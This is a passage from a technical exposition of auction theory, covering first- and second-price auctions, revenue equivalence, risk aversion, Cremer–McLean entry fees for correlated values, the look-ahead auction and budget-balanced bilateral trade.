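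Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, showed that this equilibrium is unique. He derived it for the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until a bidder accepts it. A bidder learns nothing useful before the price reaches the level they plan to accept, so choosing that level is the same decision as choosing a sealed bid.

### Leaving the shading to the auctioneer

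We can turn this equilibrium into a direct mechanism. Bidders report their values, and the bidder with the highest report wins and pays (n−1)/n of it. Bojko, McAfee and colleagues write in *Revenue Variance Minimization* that the auction shades the bids on the bidders' behalf. With two bidders, this is the half-your-report auction.

If the others are truthful, a bidder with value v who reports x gains x^(n−1) · (v − (n−1)x/n) on average. The slope of this expression is

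(n−1) · x^(n−2) · (v − x),

which is positive for reports below v and negative for reports above it. Truth is therefore the best report on average, and the mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible.

The two-bidder version is not ex-post incentive compatible, because a winner may find that a lower report would also have won, and a loser may find that a higher report would have won at a price below their value. For example, a bidder with a value of 0.8 reports it truthfully, and the auctioneer turns the report into a bid of 0.4. If the rival's value is 0.2, the rival's bid is 0.1 and the bidder overpays by almost 0.3. If the rival's value is 0.9, the rival's bid is 0.45 and the bidder loses, although they would gladly have paid 0.46.

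This bidder regrets their report for almost every value the rival could have. The rival never bids more than 0.5, so some bid below 0.8 would always have won, and 0.4 is almost never the lowest such bid. A bidder who secretly saw the rival's bid could always just beat it, paying 0.25 on average, and would gain 0.55 on average instead of 0.32. Seeing the rival's bid is therefore worth 0.23 to this bidder, whereas it is worth nothing in a second-price auction with private values.

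### What the bidder has to guess

A bidder with a value of 0.9 who expects one rival should bid 0.45. If there are actually two rivals, and both know it, the best bid is 0.6. Against two rivals who bid two thirds of their values, a bid of 0.45 wins about 46% of the time and gains 0.205 on average, while a bid of 0.6 wins 81% of the time and gains 0.243.

The direct mechanism still has this problem, because the designer has to build the number of bidders and the distribution of their values into the rules. Suppose a third bidder joins the half-your-report auction and the auctioneer still charges half the winning report. If the other two are truthful, the bidder with a value of 0.9 gains about 0.36 on average by reporting truthfully and 0.40 by reporting 1.

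Even a bidder who knows the number of rivals and the distribution of their values must still predict how the rivals will bid. If a single rival bids a third of their value instead of half, they never bid more than 1/3. The bidder with a value of 0.8 can then win for certain with a bid just above 1/3, and pays more than necessary by bidding 0.4.

When bidders are not alike, the first-price rule can also give the good to a bidder who values it less. In an example of Vickrey's, everyone knows that one bidder's value is 0.8, and the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the first bidder's bid were predictable, the second would bid slightly more, so in equilibrium the first bids at random between 0.4 and 0.64. The second, with value v, bids 0.8 − 0.16/v. At a value of 0.9 this is about 0.62, so the second bidder sometimes loses even though the first values the good less.

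The bidder whose value everyone knows gains 0.16 on average in this auction and would gain 0.32 in a second-price auction, where rivals gain nothing from knowing that value. Vickrey guessed from this one example that changing to the second-price rule generally hurts bidders who know more about their rivals and helps those who know less. The seller may gain or lose. In the example, the change lowers the average price if the known value is above about 0.43 and raises it if the value is below that.

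### Equal payments on average

When bidders are alike, the two auctions earn the seller the same revenue on average. The table compares them for a bidder with a value of 0.8 and one rival.

| | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Best bid | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Does the best bid depend on beliefs about the rival? | Yes | No |
| Chance of winning | 80% | 80% |
| Average price when winning | 0.4 | 0.4 |
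| Standard deviation of that price | 0 | 0.23 |
| Average gain, with zero for a loss | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Standard deviation of the gain | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The equal averages are an instance of the revenue equivalence theorem. In any Bayesian incentive compatible auction with independent private values, a bidder's average gain rises with their value at a rate equal to their probability of winning. The reason is the one we saw for ex-post incentive compatible auctions: types just above and just below can imitate each other. Write X(v) for the probability that a bidder with value v wins. If a bidder with value 0 gains nothing, then

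average payment of type v = v · X(v) − ∫ X(u) du, with u running from 0 to v.

Only the probabilities of winning appear on the right-hand side, so any two auctions that always give the good to the bidder who values it most must collect the same average payment from each type. For the bidder with a value of 0.8, the formula gives 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32, which is the 80% chance of winning times the bid of 0.4. The seller earns (n−1)/(n+1) on average, or 1/3 with two bidders. Charging only the second-highest bid does not reduce the seller's average revenue, because bidders bid more.

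The theorem also covers less familiar rules, such as the all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins but everybody pays their bid. With two bidders the equilibrium bid is v²/2, so the bidder with a value of 0.8 pays 0.32 whether they win or lose. The seller again earns 1/3 on average.

The theorem requires that bidders be risk-neutral with independent values, and that the two auctions give each type the same chance of winning. Vickrey's example with a known value does not meet the last requirement, which is why average prices could differ there.

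### How much prices and gains vary

Vickrey found that, across all possible values, the variance of the price is 2n/(n−1) times as large in the second-price auction as in the first-price auction, and the variance of the winner's gain is n² times as large. With two bidders, both ratios are 4. With ten bidders, the ratio is about 2.2 for the price and 100 for the gain, because a first-price winner can never gain more than 0.1, while a second-price winner can occasionally gain almost 1.

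Bojko and colleagues prove that, among ex-post individually rational auctions that allocate a single good in the same way and never pay bidders, charging winners their own equilibrium bid minimises the variance of the seller's revenue and of each bidder's payment and gain. Losers must pay nothing in these auctions, and revenue equivalence fixes what a bidder with a given value pays on average when they win. A first-price rule charges exactly that average every time, while under any other rule the price varies around it. The result builds on *Auction Form Preferences of Risk-Averse Bid Takers* (Waehrer, Harstad and Rothkopf, 1998), which showed that every risk-averse seller facing similar, risk-neutral bidders prefers a first-price auction with a suitable reserve price to any other standard auction. The more risk-averse the seller, the lower the reserve they should set, since a high reserve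 may leave the good unsold.

If participation only has to be worthwhile at the interim stage, losers can be made to pay, and different measures of risk can give conflicting results. In the all-pay auction, a bidder who knows their own value knows exactly what they will pay. A bidder with a value of 0.8 gains 0.48 by winning and loses 0.32 by losing. Fixing the payment makes the bidder's position riskier, since the standard deviation of their gain is 0.32, twice as high as in the first-price auction and higher even than in the second-price auction. The seller's revenue is not especially steady either, because two high-value bidders both pay a lot and two low-value bidders both pay little.

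Under interim participation, the first-price auction still minimises the variance of revenue when bidders' values come from the same distribution. When the distributions differ, Bojko and colleagues find that the seller can do slightly better. In their example, one bidder's value is uniformly distributed and the other's tends to be higher. The best rule occasionally gives the good to the second bidder but charges the first, which lowers the variance from about 0.0153 to 0.0127.

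A seller with several goods can eliminate the variance in revenue. Suppose three bidders with uniform values compete for two identical items, and write w for the second-highest value. The highest bidder pays (2 − w)/4 and the second-highest pays w/4, so the seller always receives exactly 0.5. Each bidder is willing to take part at the interim stage, and truthful reporting is best on average. But if the values are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the highest bidder pays 0.45 for an item worth 0.4. Ex-post individual rationality rules out this guaranteed income, because bidders with tiny values could not pay a total of 0.5 without losing money. Even under this constraint, a seller of two items can shift more of the payment to the highest bidder and make revenue somewhat steadier than if both winners paid their own bids.

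### Risk-averse bidders bid more

So far the bidders have been risk-neutral. Suppose instead that two bidders each get satisfaction g^a from a gain of g, where a lies between 0 and 1 and a lower a means more risk aversion. If the rival bids v/(1+a), a bid of b wins with probability (1+a)b, so the bidder's average satisfaction is

(1+a) · b · (v − b)^a.

This is largest when v − b = a · b, which gives b = v/(1+a). With a = 1, each bidder again bids half their value. With a = 1/2, the square-root case from the last section, each bidder bids two thirds of their value, so the bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.533 instead of 0.4.

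Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions*, explain why cautious people bid more by asking which of two bids is safer. One bid is safer than another if anyone who prefers it would still prefer it after becoming more risk-averse. Our bidder gains 0.4 or nothing by bidding 0.4, and 0.3 or nothing by bidding 0.5. The higher bid is safer because it gives up some of the gain from winning to make losing less likely, much like buying insurance. They prove that if all bidders become more risk-averse, equilibrium bids rise or stay the same at every value, even when the bidders' values are correlated.

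In a second-price auction, risk aversion doesn't change the best bid for someone who knows what the good is worth to them, but it lowers the best bid for someone who is unsure. Suppose the tractor is equally likely to be worth 40 or 80 to the farmer, whatever anyone else knows. A risk-neutral farmer bids 60. If the farmer has 40 in savings and their satisfaction is the square root of their final wealth, they should bid only 57.5. A higher bid exposes the farmer to more risk here because it makes them more likely to win a tractor of uncertain value, while losing would leave their savings unchanged.

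Kirchkamp, Reiss and Sadrieh (2008), in *A pure variation of risk in first-price auctions*, tested how much of the high bidding in laboratory auctions comes from risk aversion. Participants bid in pairs, with values between 50 and 100, and chose a bid for each of several possible values. The computer then played 50 auctions with these bids and paid participants for one, ten or all 50 of them. Paying for all 50, which averages out most of the luck, lowered the average bid at a value of 100 from 89.6 to 82.0, where a risk-neutral bidder would bid 75. It also reduced the squared distance from risk-neutral bidding by 45.5%. Risk aversion therefore seems to explain only part of the high bidding. The evidence is mixed, however, because paying for ten auctions lowered the high bids almost as much but did not reduce the overall squared distance, partly because bids at low values fell too far.

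### Which auction risk-averse bidders prefer

A risk-averse bidder may prefer the second-price auction, even though its outcome is less predictable, because the steadier price in a first-price auction can be too high in equilibrium. Take the bidder with a value of 0.8 and square-root satisfaction again. The second-price auction is worth as much to them as a certain gain of 0.228. The first-price auction would be worth 0.256 if both bidders still bid half their values, because its price is steadier. In equilibrium, however, both bid two thirds of their values, which reduces its worth to 0.171.

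Matthews (1987), in *Comparing Auctions for Risk Averse Buyers*, showed that when types are independent, bidders with decreasing absolute risk aversion prefer the second-price auction. Such bidders mind a gamble of a given size less as they get richer, as they do with square-root satisfaction. Bidders with constant absolute risk aversion, whose dislike of such a gamble does not depend on their wealth, are indifferent, because the first-price auction's higher bids exactly cancel the benefit of its steadier price. Types are affiliated when, roughly, a bidder with a high value should expect rivals to have high values too. In that case, bidders with constant absolute risk aversion prefer the first-price auction, and those with decreasing absolute risk aversion may prefer either.

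The seller gains from the higher bids. With square-root satisfaction and two bidders, a first-price auction earns 4/9 on average, while a second-price auction earns only 1/3. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Optimal Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers*, prove that the first-price auction earns more from risk-averse bidders under quite general conditions. They also show that a seller could earn even more by using risk deliberately. The best auction for the seller may fine losers who bid low, which makes eager bidders afraid to bid low. It may also compensate losers who bid very high. The most eager bidder then bears no risk, whereas eager bidders bear the most risk in both standard auctions.

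Whether an auction reduces "bidder risk" therefore depends on which risk we mean. With private values, bidders in a second-price auction do not need to guess rivals' types or strategies, but they cannot predict the price. In a first-price auction, bidders face less outcome risk because they know in advance what they will pay if they win, but they have to guess rivals' types and strategies to find the right bid. This advantage also depends on how well they guess. A bidder who does not know whether there are one or two rivals cannot tell whether they are bidding far too little. Matthews found that bidders with decreasing absolute risk aversion would rather the seller announced the number of bidders before a first-price auction, but that if types are independent, they prefer the second-price auction even when the number is announced.

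## An auction with entry fees set by rivals' bids

A truthful bidder in a second-price auction never loses money, and neither does anyone who shades their bid in a first-price auction. A seller who instead promises only that bidders will not lose on average can often collect the entire surplus if the bidders' private values are correlated, so that a bidder's own value helps them guess a rival's. The seller does this by charging each bidder an entry fee that depends on the rivals' bids, and truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy.

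### A fee that no bid can change

Suppose the tractor goes to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, and every bidder also pays a tenth of the highest rival bid, win or lose. The farmer, whose value is 60, bids 60. If the highest rival bid is 45, the farmer wins, pays 45 plus a fee of 4.50, and gains 10.50. If the highest rival bid is 70, the farmer loses and still owes 7. The farmer's bid does not affect the fee, so bidding 60 is still a dominant strategy.

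The same holds for any fee that depends only on the rivals' reports. The fee appears on both sides of every truthfulness inequality and cancels, like the flat charge in the half-your-report auction, even when values are interdependent. It is part of the term h in the general formula for truthful, efficient payments. Ex-post individual rationality required h to be at most W(without i), a limit the seller is now ignoring.

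The fee does affect participation. A bidder with the lowest possible value gains nothing in a second-price auction, so any positive fee leaves them with a loss. Interim individual rationality allows this loss if the seller pays the bidder in other cases and the bidder expects to break even. When values are independent, all bidders have the same beliefs about their rivals whatever their own value, so they expect the same fee. The lowest-value bidder would stay out if that expected fee were positive, so the seller gains nothing from the fee. When values are correlated, the seller can choose fees that average zero for a low-value bidder but are positive on average for a high-value bidder.

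### Solving for the fees

Lavi and Feldman, in *Optimal Auctions For Correlated Private Values*, give an example with two bidders who each value the good at 1/2 or 1. Both values are 1/2 with probability 1/3, both are 1 with probability 1/3, and each of the two mismatches has probability 1/6. Whatever a bidder's own value, the rival's is the same with probability 2/3.

In a second-price auction, a bidder with value 1 gains 1/2 if the rival's value is 1/2 and nothing otherwise, which averages 1/6. A bidder with value 1/2 never gains anything. Let a be the fee when the rival reports 1, and b the fee when the rival reports 1/2. The seller wants each type's average fee to equal its average gain:

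(2/3)a + (1/3)b = 1/6 for a bidder with value 1

(1/3)a + (2/3)b = 0 for a bidder with value 1/2.

The second equation gives a = −2b, and the first then gives b = −1/6 and a = 1/3. So each bidder pays 1/3 if the rival reports 1 and receives 1/6 if the rival reports 1/2.

| Own value | Rival's value | Probability | Gain before the fee | Fee | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/6 |
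| 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

In the second row, a bidder loses the auction and still has to pay 1/3. In the fourth row, both bidders lose 1/3, since even the winner pays the good's full value plus 1/3. A bidder therefore loses money half the time. But each type breaks even on average: a bidder with value 1/2 has a 2/3 chance of gaining 1/6 and a 1/3 chance of losing 1/3, and a bidder with value 1 has a 1/3 chance of gaining 2/3 and a 2/3 chance of losing 1/3.

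The second-price auction earns 2/3 on average, and the fees add 1/12 from each bidder, for a total of 5/6. This is the whole surplus, since the higher of the two values is 1/2 with probability 1/3 and 1 otherwise. The fees also increase the seller's risk. With them, revenue is 1/6 when both values are 1/2, 2/3 when they differ and 5/3 when both are 1, so its standard deviation is 0.62, compared with 0.24 without the fees.

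The fees also bring back some strategic uncertainty. A bidder can choose a report without beliefs about the rival, but needs them to decide whether to enter. If the rival always reports 1, a bidder with value 1/2 loses 1/3 whatever it reports.

### Weak correlation and large fees

The fees are moderate in this example because the values are strongly correlated. Let r be the probability that the rival's value matches one's own, with both values still equally likely overall. A bidder with value 1 now gains (1 − r)/2 on average before the fee, and the two equations become

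r·a + (1 − r)·b = (1 − r)/2

(1 − r)·a + r·b = 0.

Their solution is

a = r(1 − r) / (2(2r − 1)) and b = −(1 − r)² / (2(2r − 1)).

At r = 2/3 these are the fees we already have. At r = 0.51, a bidder pays about 6.25 if the rival reports 1 and receives about 6.00 if the rival reports 1/2, for a good worth at most 1. Bidders with values 1 and 1/2 now have almost the same beliefs about the rival, so the fee must vary widely with the rival's report to make their average fees differ by 0.245. The fees grow without limit as r approaches 1/2. In theory, the seller can still extract the bidders' entire surplus at r = 0.501, but at exactly 1/2 the values are independent, the equations have no solution, and the seller can extract nothing extra.

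### When suitable fees exist

Write g(s) for what a bidder of type s gains on average in the second-price auction, and π(t | s) for the probability that this bidder gives to the list t of rivals' types. The seller needs fees c(t) that satisfy

Σ π(t | s) · c(t) = g(s) for every own type s,

where the sum runs over all lists t. Put the probabilities in a table with one row for each own type and one column for each list. The equations have a solution for every possible set of gains if the rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. In the example the rows are (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), while at r = 1/2 they would be identical. The table must also have at least as many columns as rows.

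This full-rank condition comes from Cremer and McLean, who first showed full extraction in a 1985 article. Their 1988 paper, *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, gives the exact conditions for it under each kind of truthfulness. If truth only has to be best on average, the fee may also depend on the bidder's own report, and it is enough that no row is an average of the others with non-negative weights, which is a weaker condition. The seller can then attach a bet to each report that, on average, breaks even for the type who should make that report and loses money for every other type.

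Even this condition is stronger than some sellers need. Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo show in *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation* that the buyer's values matter as well as the buyer's beliefs. For example, a buyer may be one of three types, and everyone will see a red or blue signal after the sale. The first type, with probability 0.4, values the good at 1 and is sure the signal will be red. The second, with probability 0.2, values it at 2 and thinks either colour equally likely. The third, with probability 0.4, values it at 1 and is sure the signal will be blue.

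If the charge can depend only on the colour, a seller who wants every type to buy can charge at most 1 for either colour, and earns 1. Suppose instead that the buyer can choose between two contracts, one charging 1 on red and 3 on blue, and the other the reverse. The first and third types pick the contract that costs them 1, and the second type pays 2 on average with either. The seller earns 1.2, the entire surplus, even though the second type's beliefs are an average of the other two types' beliefs. Truthful choice is optimal only on average, because a buyer of the second type who picks the first contract and then sees blue wishes they had picked the other. Albert and colleagues prove that the best revenue under Bayesian incentive compatibility can exceed the best under ex-post incentive compatibility by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of types.

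If each bidder has a fixed finite number of types, and there are at least as many possible lists of rivals' types, almost every joint distribution has full rank. Economists have disagreed about whether this makes full extraction typical. Zvika Neeman pointed out in 2004 that full extraction fails when bidders with different values hold the same beliefs about their rivals. If one farmer values the tractor at 60 and another at 80, but both expect the same of their rivals, any fee costs them the same on average, and the second keeps the difference. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, traced the full-rank result to the fact that the distributions it covers do not form a convex family. Mixing a distribution that allows full extraction with one that does not produces a distribution in which some types share beliefs but have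 different values, so full extraction is the exception once mixtures are allowed. Chen and Xiong replied in 2013 that full extraction is typical under a topological definition. These results do not show whether real bidders' beliefs reveal their values, which a seller would need to know.

### Objections to the fees

Cremer and McLean did not expect to see such auctions, writing that intuition and informal evidence "suggest that this result is counterfactual" (quoted in Nishimura 2022, *An Experimental Study of Crémer–McLean Auctions*). Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, call the result a puzzle for mechanism design because it suggests that private information is often worth nothing to the people who have it. Most explanations of the puzzle drop one of the result's assumptions.

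The most obvious assumption is that bidders are risk-neutral. They gain nothing on average, so any risk-averse bidder will stay out unless the seller compensates them. Suppose a bidder's wealth is 100 and their utility is the logarithm of that wealth, which is a moderate degree of risk aversion. When correlation is weak, at r = 0.51, they need about 0.2 in compensation to accept the fees, but the fees bring in only 0.12 per bidder. With fees a third as large, the seller could still earn about 0.02. When correlation is strong, at r = 2/3, risk aversion matters very little, because the same bidder needs only about 0.001 and the fees bring in 0.08.

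Bidders' limited funds cause a similar problem. If the seller cannot collect a fee above 1 from anyone, then at r = 0.51 it has to cut both fees to about a sixth of their size, and the revenue from them falls in proportion. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) credits Jacques Robert with showing that full extraction fails under either risk aversion or limited liability, and adds that it also fails if payments can depend only on the bids.

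Bidders can also collude. In the example, if both have value 1 and report truthfully, they lose a total of 2/3. If both report 1/2, the winner pays 1/2, each receives 1/6, and together they gain 5/6. Colluding raises their joint payoff by 1.5, compared with 0.5 in the plain second-price auction.

The fees also give bidders a reason to investigate their rivals, which the second-price auction does not. A bidder with value 1 who learns the rival's value before entering can stay out whenever that value is also 1, and gains 2/9 on average instead of nothing. Yamashita studies a seller who must allow for bidders acquiring such information. The seller then cannot always extract the full surplus, and the second-price auction is the best of the efficient mechanisms.

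Nishimura tested the fees in an online experiment where some of these problems could not arise. The 150 participants knew the distribution of values, could not leave, and played 40 rounds in fixed pairs. Values were 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, and the two bidders' values matched 40% of the time. In the second-price version, a bidder received 18 if the rival bid 0, but paid 42 if the rival bid 40. Revenue was 83% above the prediction because participants kept bidding more than their values, and on average they lost money. In a first-price version with more complicated fees, revenue was 24% above the prediction. Spite may explain part of the excess, since raising a bid from 30 to 40 costs the rival 24 points. Participants would presumably have left if they could, so the extra revenue does not count in favour of the fees.

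### A seller who has the distribution slightly wrong

The fees also require the seller to know the distribution almost exactly. Suppose the seller sets them for r = 0.51. An error of one percentage point in either direction then drives out half the bidders. If r is really 0.50, a bidder with value 1/2 expects to lose 0.12 and stays away, and if r is really 0.52, a bidder with value 1 expects to lose 0.13 and stays away.

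The seller could lower the fees to keep every bidder in the auction. But if the seller cannot rule out r = 0.50, values may be independent, and then any fees that a bidder with value 1/2 will accept bring in nothing on average. At r = 2/3 the same error does much less damage. The larger of the two possible losses is 0.01, so the seller can cut the fees by a flat 0.01 and keep most of the 0.08 they earn from each bidder.

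Lopomo and colleagues prove a similar result for any finite number of types. They assume that the seller knows only a set of beliefs each type might hold, and require that each type be willing to participate and choose truthfully under every belief in its set. Full extraction is still possible if the sets are small enough, but not if they are large enough. Their results for a continuous range of types, which date back to a 2009 working paper, are less favourable to the seller. In that case, the seller cannot tell apart the beliefs of types close to each other, however small the error. *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2021) shows that, under suitable conditions on beliefs, a monotone auction remains truthful only if it is ex-post incentive compatible.

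*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2018) considers a seller who does not know the distribution but has a finite list of candidates and some samples from the true one. If each candidate has full rank, the seller can extract the full surplus whichever one is true by letting the fees depend on the samples as well. The number of samples needed is one plus the number of candidates, minus the dimension of the space the candidates span. For two different candidates, one sample is enough.

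The seller has to make up for the missing data with even larger bets. Suppose r is either 0.51 or 0.52, and the seller has one past pair of values. The two values are only slightly more likely to match if r is 0.52, so the fees have to differ greatly depending on whether they match. A bidder whose rival reports 1 pays about 166 if the past values differ and receives 147 if they match.

*Mechanism Design for Correlated Valuations*, by Albert, Conitzer and colleagues, allows for infinitely many candidate distributions, as when r can be any number in a range. The seller estimates the distribution from samples, puts a margin of error around the estimate, and chooses rules that keep bidders truthful and willing to join for every distribution within that margin. A manageable number of samples brings revenue close to the full surplus if there is enough correlation, but no finite number can guarantee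 this if there is too little. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (2026) still describes the original fees as "primarily theoretical" because they require full knowledge of the distribution.

### If no bidder may lose money

Suppose the seller must satisfy ex-post individual rationality, so that losers pay nothing and winners never pay more than the good is worth to them. In the example, the best auction with truthful dominant strategies earns 3/4, more than the second-price auction's 2/3 but less than the full 5/6.

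To see why, fix one bidder and suppose the rival reports 1/2. Let x be the bidder's chance of winning with a report of 1/2. The seller can charge at most x/2 on average for that report. A bidder with value 1 who made the same report would gain at least x/2, so the seller must leave them that much for telling the truth, and can charge them at most 1 − x/2. Both values are 1/2 with probability 1/3, and this bidder has value 1 against a rival with value 1/2 with probability 1/6. From these cases the seller earns at most

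(1/3)(x/2) + (1/6)(1 − x/2) = 1/6 + x/12.

The two bidders cannot both win, so their values of x add up to at most 1, and the seller earns at most 5/12 from them in total.

If the rival reports 1, selling to a bidder who reports 1/2 lowers expected revenue. A chance z of winning would bring in at most z/2 from a bidder with value 1/2, but the seller would have to give up z/2 to a bidder with value 1, who is twice as likely to face such a rival. So the seller does best to sell for 1 when both values are 1, which adds 1/3. The total expected revenue is 5/12 + 1/3 = 3/4.

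The seller can reach this figure by splitting ties at random. The winner pays 1/2 if both bidders report 1/2, 3/4 if only the winner reports 1, and 1 if both report 1. A bidder with value 1 facing a rival with value 1/2 gains 1/4 by telling the truth. If they reported 1/2 instead, they would win half the time and gain 1/2 when they won, which also averages 1/4. The price of 3/4 is possible only because no one has a value between 1/2 and 1. A bidder with a value of 0.6 would also want to beat the low rival, and a bidder with value 1 could imitate them.

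*Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* (2010) solves the same problem for any number of bidders with a finite list of possible values, using a linear program whose solution may use lotteries. Without lotteries the problem is NP-hard, so no fast general method is likely to exist. Papadimitriou (2010), in *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors*, also shows that the best auction of this kind for two bidders need not be an ascending one.

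### The look-ahead auction

Amir Ronen proposed a much simpler auction in 2001. All bidders report their values, and the seller considers selling only to the highest bidder. The seller uses the other reports, and the fact that this bidder's value is above them, to work out how likely each of the bidder's possible values is. The seller then offers the good at the price that earns the most on average. If the bidder's report is below the price, nobody gets the good. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy because the price depends only on the rivals' reports. No truthful bidder ever loses money.

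Suppose the lower report in the example is 1/2. The other bidder has value 1 with probability 1/3, so a price of 1 earns 1/3 on average. A price of 1/2 is certain to sell and earns 1/2, so the seller chooses it. If the lower report is 1, the price is 1. The auction therefore earns 2/3, the same as the second-price auction and 89% of the best possible 3/4.

Ronen proved that the look-ahead auction always earns at least half as much as the best auction with dominant strategies and ex-post participation. The best auction collects part of its revenue from the highest bidder and the rest from everyone else. The look-ahead auction earns at least as much as the first part because it chooses the best price for the highest bidder given everything the seller has learned from the others. It also earns at least as much as the second part, because nobody else can pay more than the second-highest value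 and the look-ahead seller could always sell to the highest bidder at that price. Its revenue is therefore at least half the sum of the two parts.

*Rigidity in Mechanism Design and its Applications* (Dobzinski and Shaulker, 2022) describes an extension that considers several of the highest bidders. Its guarantee rises towards e/(e + 1), or about 73%, as it considers more of them. Dobzinski and Shaulker found no comparable rule for interim participation. If the distribution has full rank, the seller takes everything; otherwise, the seller has no simple auction with a good general guarantee. They also prove that for some distributions, any auction that earns a fixed fraction of the best interim revenue must choose its winners by a rule too irregular to describe briefly.

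### What the guarantee can cost the seller

In the example, protecting bidders from losses costs the seller a tenth of the surplus. Lavi and Feldman prove that this protection can cost the seller almost all of it. For any fraction, however small, there is a distribution with only two bidders for which the best ex-post auction earns less than that fraction of what the best interim auction earns.

Suppose one bidder's value is at least v with probability 1/v, for every v from 1 to 1,000. A seller who sets any price v in this range earns v · (1/v) = 1 on average, although the bidder's average value is 1 + ln 1,000, or about 7.9. Now add a second bidder whose value is almost zero but very slightly correlated with the first bidder's. If bidders can never be made to lose money, the correlation barely helps, and the seller still earns about 1. But if losses are allowed and the distribution has full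 rank, the seller can collect nearly 7.9 through entry fees. Replacing 1,000 with a large enough number makes the ratio between these revenues as large as we like.

The seller loses so much here because very high values are rare but account for most of the surplus. Lavi and Feldman show that the loss is limited when the average surplus is not too small compared with the highest possible value. Scale values so that the highest is 1. For any fraction β, the look-ahead auction earns at least β of the surplus if the average surplus exceeds

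φ(β) = e^(1 − 1/β) / β.

For instance, if the average surplus is above 0.0013, the seller is guaranteed at least a tenth of it. In our two-bidder example, the average surplus is 5/6, which guarantees the seller about 58% of it, and the look-ahead auction earns 80%. The large gap also depends on a type of distribution that requires huge fees when correlation is slight, so it overstates how much a real seller loses by protecting bidders.

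### When the seller takes the risk instead

Under ex-post participation, the seller can still choose between dominant-strategy and Bayesian incentive compatibility. The choice does not affect the maximum revenue when types are independent, but it can when they are correlated. In the two-bidder example, the choice makes no difference. A bidder with value 1 could report 1/2, face a low-value rival a third of the time, win half of those auctions and gain 1/2 from each win, for an average gain of 1/12. The seller must leave the bidder this gain under either condition, so the maximum revenue is still 3/4.

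With three possible values, the seller can do better. A buyer values a good at 1 with probability 1/2, and at 2 or 4 with probability 1/4 each, so prices of 1, 2 and 4 each earn 1 on average. One time in a hundred, the seller receives a signal that reveals the buyer's value. If the buyer can see this signal, the seller charges the full value whenever the signal arrives, which raises its average revenue to 1.01.

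Suppose the seller instead keeps the signal secret until the buyer has reported a value. If no signal has arrived, a buyer who reports 2 or 4 gets the good for the reported value, and a buyer who reports 1 has a two-thirds chance of getting it for 1. If a signal has arrived and confirms the report, the seller keeps the good and pays the buyer a reward of 66 for a report of 2 or 198 for a report of 4. If the signal contradicts the report, the seller keeps the good and neither side pays anything.

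When there is no signal, a buyer with value 4 could gain 2 on average by reporting either 1 or 2. The reward of 198 exactly offsets this gain, since 0.01 × 198 = 0.99 × 2. The reward of 66 does the same for a buyer with value 2. The seller earns about 1.82 from sales and pays 0.66 in rewards, leaving about 1.16. This is more than 1.01 because a buyer with value 4 who pretends to have value 2 cannot collect the reward for value 2, as the signal would reveal the lie. If the buyer could see the signal before reporting, the seller could not use it as a threat.

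We can turn this into an auction by letting a second bidder, who values the good at almost nothing, supply the signal. The rule is Bayesian incentive compatible, but truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy, because a buyer with value 4 would report 2 if they knew there was no signal. The buyer never loses money. The seller now faces the huge bet, and occasionally pays 198 to someone who values the good at 4.

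Fu, Liaw and colleagues (2017) use the same idea in *The Value of Information Concealment*, with values between 1 and a maximum H. As signals become very rare, revenue with a visible signal approaches 1, while revenue with a secret signal grows at least in proportion to ln(ln H). The gap is therefore unbounded but grows extremely slowly, since ln(ln H) is only about 3 when H is a billion. Fu and colleagues also show that the look-ahead auction earns at least a fifth of the best Bayesian revenue if the seller is not allowed to pay bidders and each bidder's value follows a regular distribution once the others' values are known. Regularity is a technical condition that often fails when bidders come from several very different groups.

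## Trade between one buyer and one seller

So far the seller has had no private information to report and has kept whatever the bidders paid. In a sale between one buyer and one seller, the seller also privately knows the lowest price they would accept. If no outsider adds or removes money, the seller must receive exactly what the buyer pays, a requirement economists call budget balance.

Suppose a farmer may buy a tractor from its owner. The tractor is worth b to the farmer and s to the owner. The two values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each trader knows only their own. If they trade whenever b is above s, their combined gain is b − s when they trade and zero when they don't. This gain averages 1/6, the most any rule can achieve.

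### Vickrey payments leave a shortfall

We can apply the second-price rule to both sides. When b is above s, the buyer pays s, the lowest report with which he could still have bought the tractor, and the seller receives b, the highest report with which she could still have sold it. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for both, and neither can lose money. But if b is 0.8 and s is 0.2, the buyer pays 0.2 and the seller receives 0.8, so someone else has to supply 0.6. Each trader gains b − s, but the trade produces only b − s in total, so the shortfall always equals the whole gain from trade, which averages 1/6.

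### Charging for average effects

The expected-externality mechanism of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet removes the shortfall by charging or paying each trader for the average effect of their report on the other side. A buyer who reports b trades with any seller whose cost is below b. This costs sellers b²/2 on average, so the buyer should pay that amount. A seller who reports s trades with any buyer whose value is above s. This is worth (1 − s²)/2 to buyers on average, so the seller should receive that amount.

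The two amounts differ, but each depends on only one trader's report, so the other trader can cover it without any change in their own incentives. Whether or not they trade, the buyer pays the seller

b²/2 + (1 − s²)/2.

The budget now balances in every case. Truth is also the best report on average. A buyer with value b who reports x gets the tractor with probability x, and the second term averages 1/3, so the buyer's average gain is

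bx − x²/2 − 1/3,

which is highest at x = b. A similar calculation works for the seller. The mechanism is therefore efficient, balanced and Bayesian incentive compatible.

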